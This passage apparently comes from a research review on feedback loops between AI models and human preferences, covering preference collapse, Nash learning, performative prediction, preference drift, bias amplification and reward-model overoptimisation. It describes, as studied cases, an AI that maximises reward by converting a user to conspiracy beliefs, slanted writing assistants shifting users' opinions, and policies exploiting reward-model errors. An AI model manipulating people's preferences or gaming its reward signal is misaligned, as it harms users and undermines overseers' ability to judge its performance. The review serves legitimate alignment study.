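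A community might prefer a model that gives different answers in proportion to how many people support each. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why standard training seldom produces one. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a reward model that captures this split perfectly scores the first slightly higher. A language model that only maximises the score then gives the first answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

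The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents total collapse, but it brings in that model's bias. When β is 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose 60% of people prefer B, but the reference model gives A 90% of the time. The odds of A are then 9 × (40/60) = 6, so the penalty leads the trained model to give A, the minority's preference, 86% of the time.

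Repeated training doesn't settle on the right mixture either. If developers replace the reference model after each round, the odds of A fall by a third each time. B moves ahead in round 6, the model passes the community's 60–40 split between rounds 6 and 7, and after 20 rounds B's probability is 99.7%.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to replace the penalty with a reward for variety. Training then maximises

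average score + entropy,

where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over answers. For two answers with scores *a* and *b*, if the model gives the first with probability p, the best p satisfies log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the model gives each answer as often as people choose it. They prove that no other term works, apart from additions that don't affect the result. Since the formula contains no reference model, repeating it with the same scores changes nothing, and the loop stays at the community's split.

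The method worked poorly on whole texts because almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and a reward for variety encourages the model to produce some of them. When the researchers used it to train OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the model's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) was about 2,340, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF, and some of its output was unreadable. They therefore applied the entropy term only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

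This version worked better. The researchers measured how far each language model's odds between pairs of answers differed from the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match. The distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, the larger model tested, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. At the setting that gave 1.57, Llama's answers were more than twice as long as with standard RLHF, and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The test compared the language models with a reward model, not people, so it can't detect errors in the reward model. This version would also be less stable in a loop, because the reference model would become narrower each round, leaving fewer answers that the entropy term could preserve.

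Matching also assumes that the scores describe the spread of opinion correctly. In the example with 55 and 45 people, a model that matched the best-fitting scores would give B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%, even though C is nobody's first choice and everybody prefers B to C.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no scores. Developers train a model to predict, for any two answers, what share of people would prefer the first. Two copies of the language model then compete in a game to produce the answer people prefer. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of answering that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other.

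Liu and colleagues prove that, assuming no ties and a negligible penalty for leaving the reference model, such a model settles on a single answer if and only if a majority prefers that answer to each other answer. In the running example, A beats both rivals, so Nash learning always gives A, whereas a reward model would lead to B. A 51–49 split between two answers also ends with only the majority's answer, as in preference collapse.

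If no answer beats all the others, the model mixes at least three. In a Condorcet cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time. With unequal margins, an answer's share depends on the margin between its two rivals. If A beats B by 20 points and the other two margins are 10 points, the model gives C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. The mixture therefore includes several views without representing them in proportion.

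How often Nash learning mixes answers therefore depends on how often a majority winner exists. Liu and colleagues prove that such winners become rare as the number of possible answers grows. With three raters, the chance that a winner exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, and with large panels it falls almost as fast as one over the number of answers. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a shared random distribution in which no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than another. Real raters often agree for good reasons, such as one answer being correct, which makes a winner more likely.

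When there are only a few possible answers, one often beats all the others, even if preferences are drawn at random. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the proportions of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, and only about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. In the other 94%, one answer beat both of the others, and Nash learning would have given only that answer. A developer therefore can't count on Nash learning to protect a minority when the realistic choice is between two or three positions.

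### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

Both RLHF and Nash learning can miss the answer that would satisfy people most on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss can be. It assumes that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with each answer's score equal to λ times its utility. The number λ describes how closely people's choices follow their utilities. To find a method's distortion, the paper takes the worst possible community and divides the highest average utility any allowed model could reach by the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 4 means the method might deliver only a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

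Their bounds use the quantity

D = (λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)),

which is close to λ/2 when λ is large. They hold with unlimited comparisons, so more data would not lower them.

| Method | Distortion if the model may move freely | Distortion if it must stay near a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
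| RLHF | Above D and at most D²; at least about λ when λ is large | Can grow exponentially with λ |

Gölz and colleagues suggest interpreting these numbers by how often people choose an answer worth nothing to them over a perfect one. If they do so 1% of the time, λ is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43% of the achievable average utility, while RLHF without a reference model guarantees only 18%.

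Some loss is unavoidable because votes understate strong preferences. Suppose λ is 4.6 and 10% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer, while the remaining 90% get 0 from A and 0.048 from each of the others. When A is compared with another answer, the minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks the other answer 55% of the time. The minority's preference is about 21 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves a person's probability of picking their preferred answer only nine times as far from 50%. Every comparison in the community then comes out even. A's average utility is 0.10 and that of every other answer is 0.043, but a method can only guess this from the votes.

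D is the maximum size of this effect. Nash learning's answers win at least half the time against the answers with the highest average utility, so Gölz and colleagues need to convert only that one win rate into utilities, and D applies once. Their bound for RLHF needs the conversion twice, because they have to compare RLHF's choice with the best answer through the other answers that raters saw.

The exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can give. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers. To illustrate with λ = 4.6, suppose 96% of people get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.22 from A and 0 from B, while the other 4% get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Nearly all comparisons involve C. B beats C 4.9% of the time, mostly because the 4% strongly prefer B, and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets a higher score than A. If the reference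 model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps C rare and training can only favour A or B. It favours B, which gives an average utility of 0.04, although A would give 0.21.

RLHF's loss can be arbitrarily large if developers choose the two answers in each pair jointly instead of drawing them independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, fits the same kind of scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

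These are worst cases, and it is unclear how close real communities come to them. The question also remains open for RLHF when the compared answers come from the reference model itself, which is the case most like a feedback loop. Gölz and colleagues know of no example in that case worse than the one without a reference model, but they have not proved that none exists. High average utility would not guarantee fairness, because a method can reach it while leaving some people with nothing.

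### When divided users pick from several outputs

The loops in which users pick outputs and developers train on the picks need their own analysis. Zhao and colleagues extend Ferbach and colleagues' proofs to raters who disagree. When many outputs are on show, the update works as before, except that e^(reward) becomes

Q(x) = the average of e^(reward) across people.

Without reference data, the loop therefore converges on the outputs with the highest Q.

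Q is the average of e^(reward), not of the reward itself, so enthusiasm counts for more than dislike. If everybody gives answer A a reward of 1, its Q is 2.7. If half of the community gives answer B a reward of 2 and the other half gives it −1, its average reward is only 0.5, but its Q is 3.9. The loop converges on B, which half the community dislikes. A Borda count, by contrast, tends to give strong feelings too little weight.

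For smaller numbers of outputs, Zhao and colleagues' proofs assume that opinions vary equally around every output, so they don't cover a case where one answer is divisive and another is acceptable to everyone. The researchers suspect that large differences in how much opinions vary could prevent convergence, but they leave the question open.

Another assumption in Zhao and colleagues' model matters even more for minorities. Opinions vary independently from one displayed output to the next, as if a different person had judged each one. Real users look at all the options and pick their own favourite. Suppose 60% of people always pick A if they can and 40% always pick B. In Zhao and colleagues' model, A has the higher Q and eventually takes over. But if each user judges all the options, and there are many options, nearly every user finds a copy of their favourite. The picks then split 60 to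 40, and so do the next model's outputs.

The number of outputs shown determines how large a minority must be for its favourite to survive. Say B has become rare, with a small share ε of the model's outputs. A set of K outputs then contains B with a probability of about K × ε, and the user picks it 40% of the time, so B's share in the next round is about 0.4 × K × ε. With two outputs this is 0.8ε, and B dies out. With four it is 1.6ε, and B recovers. A group with such firm tastes keeps its favourite if it makes up more than 1/K of the users, which is more than a quarter on a site that shows four pictures and more than half if people compare only two.

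When people's preferences are milder, they sometimes pick the other side's favourite, so preserving the minority's preferences takes more options or a larger minority. The calculation still suggests that the pairwise comparisons common in chatbot training are an especially poor format for this.

### An owner who filters before the public

So far all the raters have had the same role. In practice, a company usually decides which outputs its model learns from, and the public reacts to what the company releases. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game between an Owner and a Public, each with a fixed reward for every output.

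In each round, the Owner draws several outputs from the current model and picks among them with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on its own reward. Developers train the next model on these picks. The Public then picks among the new model's outputs in the same way, using its own reward, for example by sharing or upvoting them. The Public's picks join the dataset for later rounds. Falahati and colleagues assume that these filtered outputs eventually far outnumber the original data, and that training reproduces the picks perfectly.

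They prove that the end point depends on how far the two sides' favourite outputs overlap.

- If both sides have the same favourites, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. Agreement speeds up the loss of variety.
- If some favourites are shared, only those survive. Outputs that one side loves and the other merely likes disappear.
- If the two sides share no favourites, only the Owner's favourites survive, and among these the ones that the Public likes best.

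The third result is the most troubling for a loop that is supposed to follow a community, because it limits the Public to choosing among the Owner's favourites. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to the Owner's first move, but the equations in their main text do not establish it. In those equations, each new model learns from the Owner's picks, and the paper treats the dataset containing the Public's picks as having roughly the same distribution as the model. Taken literally, this gives the Public no influence, and every favourite of the Owner would survive in its original proportion.

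If the Public's picks instead make up all the material for the next round, and both sides see many outputs at a time, the order of moves does not matter. The Owner's picks multiply each output's probability by e^(Owner's reward) and the Public's by e^(Public's reward), so the outputs with the highest combined reward survive. Suppose the Owner gives outputs A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 0.8, and the Public gives them 0, 1 and 0.8. Under the theorem, A wins, but by this calculation C wins, although neither side ranks it first. The Owner-first result does follow if the Public's picks are a small enough part of the training data, but the Owner's power then comes from controlling most of the data.

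Moving first does help when people see few outputs. Suppose A and B are the only outputs and start with equal shares. People see two outputs at a time, and each side picks its favourite 73% of the time when both appear. The Owner's picks raise A's share from 50% to 61.6%, and the Public's picks then lower it to 50.6%. The Public doesn't fully reverse the Owner's gain because fewer of its pairs contain both outputs. The remaining gain compounds, and A reaches 81% after 20 rounds and 97% after 30. If the Public moved first, B would win by the same margin. But the Owner loses despite moving first if A starts below about 44%.

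Falahati and colleagues ran two simulations. In one, outputs were points on a plane, and each side preferred the points inside its own circle. When the circles did not overlap, the points gathered in the part of the Owner's circle that the Public liked best, as the theorem predicts. But the two sides had mirror-image preferences of equal strength, so the run can't show whether a Public with stronger preferences would have overcome the Owner's advantage.

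The other simulation trained GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences chosen for their length. When the two sides' preferred lengths didn't overlap, sentences settled at around four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. If the first range is correct, four words is a compromise outside both sides' ranges, which fits the combined-reward calculation better than the theorem.

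Their best-known result is an impossibility theorem. If the two sides' favourites differ, they prove, no loop of this kind can have all of the following properties:

- **Coverage:** outputs that only the Owner ranks first and outputs that only the Public ranks first both keep a positive share.
- **Equal influence:** swapping the two sides' rewards does not change the end point.
- **Independence from the start:** every initial model that can produce all the outputs leads to the same end point.

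Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which property to give up, but their other theorems imply that the loop never achieves coverage, even if designers give up both of the other properties. When favourites are partly shared, only the shared ones survive, and when none are shared, only the Owner's survive.

The combined-reward calculation explains the conflict. The loop keeps two outputs only if their combined rewards tie exactly. Their shares then depend on the initial model, because repeatedly multiplying both by the same factor preserves their original proportions. If only one output survives, there is no coverage. Equal influence causes no difficulty here, because adding the rewards treats both sides alike. But it depends on honest feedback, since either side could win by exaggerating its reward. Falahati and colleagues prove that neither side gains from lying, but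 their argument concerns the end points in their own theorems, where strength of preference doesn't matter.

The theorem also assumes that filtered outputs far outweigh all other training data. If developers instead add a fixed share of reference data to every round, and these data include both sides' favourites, each favourite keeps at least its part of that share. With many outputs to choose from, Zhao and colleagues' convergence result then applies to the combined reward, so the loop reaches the same end point whatever the initial model, and swapping the two sides' rewards changes nothing. All three properties hold, but the end point now depends on the reference data, which the owner also chooses in most companies.

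## When the AI changes what the community prefers

The proofs so far treat people's preferences as fixed. If people instead come to like what they often see, the loop can settle on an answer that the community prefers by then, even though most members would have rejected it at the start.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which affect the outcome they predict. Its theory covers developers who keep retraining a model on data that the model's own predictions have altered.

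Developers might hope to reach one of two kinds of model. A stable model is the best fit for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the smallest error when each candidate is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but their equations also apply to a recommender system with two groups of users. Suppose 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would like a certain video without the system's influence. The system promotes the video to users it predicts will like it, which affects their opinions. For each percentage point that the predicted share for a group is above or below 50%, the actual share moves 0.2 points in the same direction.

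The first model predicts 70% for the first group, which raises the true share to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, which raises it to 74.8%, and retraining settles at 75%. The prediction is then exactly right, but five of the 75 points come from the system's influence. The optimal model predicts 83%, although only 77% then like the video. Its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 instead of 0.188) because exaggerated predictions make people within each group more alike and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here means best by the developer's measure of error, and users might choose a different model.

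Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best fit, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε × β / γ. If that factor is a half, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. A small ε also keeps the stable and optimal models close together, since the greatest possible distance between them is proportional to ε.

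When people react strongly to a model's predictions, there may be no stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a traffic jam and crowd onto it when the app predicts none. A forecast of no jam then causes a jam. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, the road empties, and the forecasts keep alternating with each retraining.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this field, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of the three conditions on curvature, smoothness and sensitivity fails. Large neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition, because many different settings of their weights fit the data about equally well. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the theory in terms of what a network predicts instead of its weights. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved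 Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that developers can reach a stable model in a broader class of problems if they retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest.

The original theory also assumes that a given model leads to the same data no matter when developers release it. But people's reactions to a model may depend on what they remember from earlier versions.

### Whatever leads at the start tends to win

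Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, include this kind of memory. They start from the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, in which users pick outputs and developers train the next model on the picks, but they let the users' preference move. Each output has a list of features, such as its topic or tone. The community's preference, w, is a list of weights on those features, and an output's reward is how well its features match the weights. Developers may again mix in reference data. After each round of training, the preference moves:

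new w = (1 − b) × w + b × (average features of the new model's outputs).

The drift rate b measures how quickly the community's preference moves towards the model's current output. At b = 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way in every round.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any single output can be an end point of the feedback loop, where the model produces only that output and the community's preference matches it exactly. A loop with a thousand possible outputs therefore has at least a thousand end points, and the starting conditions determine which one it reaches.

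In one example, a model initially gives two unrelated answers, A and B, equally often, with many outputs on show. The community's initial weights are 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B. If preferences stayed fixed, A's share would rise to 60% after 20 rounds. With a drift rate of 0.1, it reaches 84% and the weight on A rises to 0.65, because each gain for A also makes people like A more.

Suppose that the model starts by giving B 60% of the time, while the community still slightly prefers A. With fixed preferences, A would catch up after about 20 rounds and go on to win. With drift, the community comes to prefer B in the first round, and after 20 rounds B makes up 99% of the outputs. A poll at that point would show that people prefer B, even though they preferred A at the start.

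Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. For unrelated outputs, their theorem guarantees it only if one output already makes up more than seven eighths of what the model produces and the community's preference is already close to that output. The more general claim that a slight lead is enough depends on calculations like the one above and on simulations.

They prove that with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same end point from any start. In the example of A and B, the proof requires reference data to make up 99.7% of the training data. Solving the equations directly shows that a third is enough if the reference data contain both answers equally often. With only 10% reference data, whichever answer gets ahead still ends up with a share of about 91%.

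Wei and colleagues tested the loop on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using a formula to simulate the users. When the simulated users initially wanted only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially wanted only cats, the share of cats rose in the same way. When 90% of the photographs in every round were real, the ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

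These runs provide little evidence about drift. The users began with an extreme preference and their drift rate was only 0.01, so after 20 rounds about 82% of the preference vector still came from its starting value. A fixed preference for airplanes would also have filled the model's output with airplanes, as it did in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment. The simulated users also chose so decisively that the theorem would have allowed only about one picked image in ten billion, so the proof does not explain the stability at 90% real photographs. Wei and colleagues also ran the loop on text, using GPT-2 and AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, and report that those results support the theory.

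### The choice of reference data

If every starting point leads to the same end point, the community's original preference has no effect on where the loop ends, and whoever chooses the reference data in effect chooses what the community will come to like. If half of the training data are reference data and 70% of those are examples of A, the loop in the example settles with A at 78% of the outputs. The community's weights become 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B, even if nearly everybody preferred B at first.

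Wei and colleagues treat this as an opportunity. Their method lets a platform name the features it wants to preserve, set a minimum for each, and find the cheapest reference data that guarantee those minimums. The guarantee holds even if users never pick anything with the protected feature. To keep birds at 5% of the output, for example, the platform makes reference pictures of birds 5% of each round's training data.

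In a test on CIFAR-10, they required frogs, horses, ships and trucks to keep at least 8% each, and assumed that pictures of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as pictures of airplanes or cars.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Final share of the four protected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
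| Designed by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

Two mixtures met the target, and the designed one did so at about two thirds of the other's cost. The reported cost implies that about 97% of the designed mixture consisted of the four protected classes. Their minimums of 8% each add up to 32% of the training data, so the method largely supplied the required result directly. That is a sensible way to protect a minority taste, but someone must first decide which tastes deserve protection and how much of each to keep, and the method does not get those decisions from users. A platform could use the same procedure to preserve a minority language or to keep showing its sponsors' products.

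The influence of the reference data in these equations depends on the assumption that people have no lasting attachment to their original taste and, given enough rounds, will come to like anything. The modeled community also shares a single preference, and dissatisfied users have no rival AI to move to. If people kept even part of their original taste, that part would continue to influence the result. Experiments are needed to determine how far real people's tastes drift.

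### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions steered the suggestions toward the view that social media is good in one group, and toward the view that it is bad in the other. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey on the same subject.

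Independent judges rated more than 9,000 sentences from the posts and found that people who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote without it. Laziness explains only part of this effect. It was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes.

The effect on opinions was smaller. In the survey, 35% of people who had written alone said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The effect size (d, measured in standard deviations) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

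Few people noticed the slant. Only 30% called the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when they contradicted their own view, and 10% did when the suggestions matched it. People who don't notice a slant would be unlikely to report it through a feedback button.

The same group published a larger study in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that warning people about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the shift.

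Warnings have worked better elsewhere. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) had people classify tissue samples with an AI's help and then without it, and found that a warning made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. A tissue sample gives people something to check the AI against, which an essay on the death penalty doesn't. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had read that its training data favoured the opposing party. The chatbot was openly arguing in that experiment, and the warning gave people a partisan reason to resist.

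All of these assistants had a strong slant by design. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. An ordinary product is probably less biased, but people may use it every day for years. The surveys show that opinions can move in the direction Wei and colleagues assume. Because participants took them soon after writing, they don't show whether the change lasts or how the effects of many sessions add up.

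### From biased people to a biased AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closer to running a full loop. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, so the researchers could measure error directly. People were slightly biased, answering "more sad" 53% of the time.

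The researchers then trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time, a tilt of 15 points. To find out why, they trained it again on artificial labels. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point tilt, the classifier reproduced only that tilt. When the labels were random apart from the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. A system trained to match noisy answers does best by giving the most common one, much as in preference collapse.

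Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces and saw the classifier's answer after each judgment. They had no overall bias before this stage. During it, they judged the faces "more sad" 56% of the time before seeing the classifier's answer for that set (d = 0.84), rising to 61% by the last block of trials. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead, did not become measurably more biased.

Both the answers and the label mattered. The share of "more sad" answers rose to 55% by the last block both when the researchers passed the classifier off as a person and when they passed people's answers off as an AI's. The label had a particularly strong effect on how often people changed their answer after a disagreement. They did so in 33% of disagreements with the classifier and 32% with people labelled as an AI, but only 11% with people they knew to be people.

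One pass through the loop turned a tilt of 3 points into one that averaged 6 and reached 11 by the end. If each further pass multiplied it again, the tilt would grow until it reached a limit. But Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so nobody knows whether this would happen. They also did not establish how long the acquired bias lasts. There was some sign that practice counteracts the tilt, since people who judged faces alone began with one and lost most or all of it as they practiced.

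The loop can also improve people's judgment. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, while an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 points to 2.7 (d = 0.28). The researchers measured the two influences as equally strong, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

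A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, and they picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

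*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from another laboratory. In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits to describe strangers from photographs, first alone and then with what they believed was an AI's advice. Advice that followed gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes removed and even reversed the original bias, but it had less influence than the stereotyped advice. An explanation written by a language model made the contrary advice more persuasive.

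If people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, then in a feedback loop an AI that repeats a common prejudice will move them further than an equally insistent AI that challenges it. But the experiment measured people's choices while the advice was on the screen, so it is weaker evidence about lasting change than Glickman and Sharot's measure, which recorded people's answers before they saw the AI's.

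### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a population that learns from an AI while the AI learns from the population. Each person makes noisy measurements of some quantity and tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the result already contains their own earlier belief, so they count that belief twice. They then report their increased confidence to the AI, and everyone counts the same beliefs again.

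If a population of N − 1 people and one AI trust each other by factors λ₁ (the AI's trust in each person) and λ₂ (each person's trust in the AI), they prove that the group settles on a false belief whenever

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Below that threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. Above it, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so chance errors in the first few measurements dominate and later evidence has little effect.

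Qiu and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet, since with 100 people it requires only that each side give the other's stated confidence a weight of slightly more than a tenth. But this assumes that the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged instead, giving each of the 100 people a weight of one hundredth, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to treat the AI as more reliable than its stated confidence implies. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows.

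They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. On each of four topics, the opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were told how far to trust the authority and received no new facts, so the result shows what such a loop can do under favourable conditions but is weak evidence about people.

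Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a record of about 840,000 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT for a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured their variety. They reasoned that if the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should start to fall faster whenever the site switches to a version of the model trained on newer human data.

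The trend in the researchers' main measure of variety turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

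Even a clear drop at each switch would not establish that the loop exists. A new version might answer in a different style or be better at certain tasks, and either could change what people write about even if the model had learned nothing from its earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest randomised trials, which chatbot companies could run most easily. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

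### When agreement is weak evidence

In the model of Wei and colleagues, a developer can't judge a feedback loop in the usual way, by asking people whether they like the result. At each single-output end point, the community prefers exactly that output, so a poll would show the same approval whether the loop had ended at A or B. More generally, people's approval is evidence of success only to the extent that they would have disapproved of a failure. If a loop that served the community's original preference and a loop that replaced it would both end with 95% approval, a developer who finds 95% approval can't tell which loop produced it.

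One response is to choose a moment at which people's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how awkward this choice is. In its main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob, who doesn't want them at first. The first exposure has a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, so each later exposure has a reward of 100. An AI that maximises the total reward, judging each step by Bob's preferences at that step, will always convert him if it has more than two steps. Over ten steps it gains 800.

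Judging everything by Bob's initial preference would prevent this, but it would fail if he already believed in conspiracy theories when he first used the AI. The AI would then keep supplying them even if he was about to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their similar example is a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial views, which would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient might otherwise have questioned. They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and conclude that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often prevents the AI from acting at all.

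One could reply that people have no untouched preferences for an AI to corrupt, because parents, schools, friends and advertisements shaped what they wanted before they opened a chatbot. Many changes of taste are also welcome. Someone who learns to enjoy difficult music has not been harmed, even if their earlier self would have been bored by it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can look desirable if we keep the numbers in Bob's case but tell a different story about them, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the AI has manipulated someone or helped them.

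This reply answers the claim that the community's starting preference is sacred, but it doesn't restore the value of the poll. Even if being shaped by an AI is no worse than being shaped by a school, approval that the AI produced is still weak evidence that it did a good job. The same is true of a school that judges itself only by how much its pupils agree with it. The incentives also differ. Schools don't usually revise their lessons every few hours according to which ones pupils enjoyed, whereas training on approval rewards a system for any change in people that makes them easier to please, whether or not anyone intended the change.

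Developers can look for evidence that the feedback loop has had less chance to influence. If a question has a right answer, as with the faces in Glickman and Sharot's study, they can check whether people's judgments have become more accurate. Otherwise, they can record what people want before exposure, tell them later how their views have changed, and ask whether they endorse the change. They can also keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older version and compare the two groups' preferences. This comparison works less well as a product spreads, because people in the older-version group read what everyone else has written with the new version.

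## Training experiments in which models learn from flawed feedback

In a controlled training experiment, researchers choose the true goal, train a model on an imperfect signal of that goal, and measure how well the model does on both as training goes on. They can therefore see how far the model drifts from the goal, which developers can't measure in a live product because nobody knows exactly what the community would prefer. The experiments also use real neural networks, so their results don't depend on the proofs' assumption of perfect training.

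These experiments need ratings for thousands of outputs, and for thousands more after every round. Few researchers can afford human raters for this, so nearly all of the experiments use another model instead.

### A large model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the usual method for these experiments. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices, just as developers train reward models on people's choices. They then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on one of the smaller reward models, and recorded the scores from both reward models.

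The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, because the answers increasingly exploited the small model's mistakes. Researchers call this overoptimisation. One way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed a simple formula:

true gain = c × d − k × d²,

where d is the square root of the distance from the original model, and c and k depend on the small reward model. The formula implies that the gain is back to zero at four times the distance at which it peaked. If picking the best of 20 answers gave the highest true score, picking the best of about 10,000 would be no better than taking an answer at random.

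The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model had about the same effect as stopping training early. It limited the damage but didn't improve the true score for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting more comparisons improves results, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whether or not the labels contain random noise. By that rule, going from a thousand to a million comparisons raises the gain by only about 41%.

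Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates how real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But a gold model applies one fixed standard, so it doesn't reproduce human raters' disagreements, their fatigue or the way earlier rounds can sway them. The experiment also counts any bias in the gold model as part of the truth.

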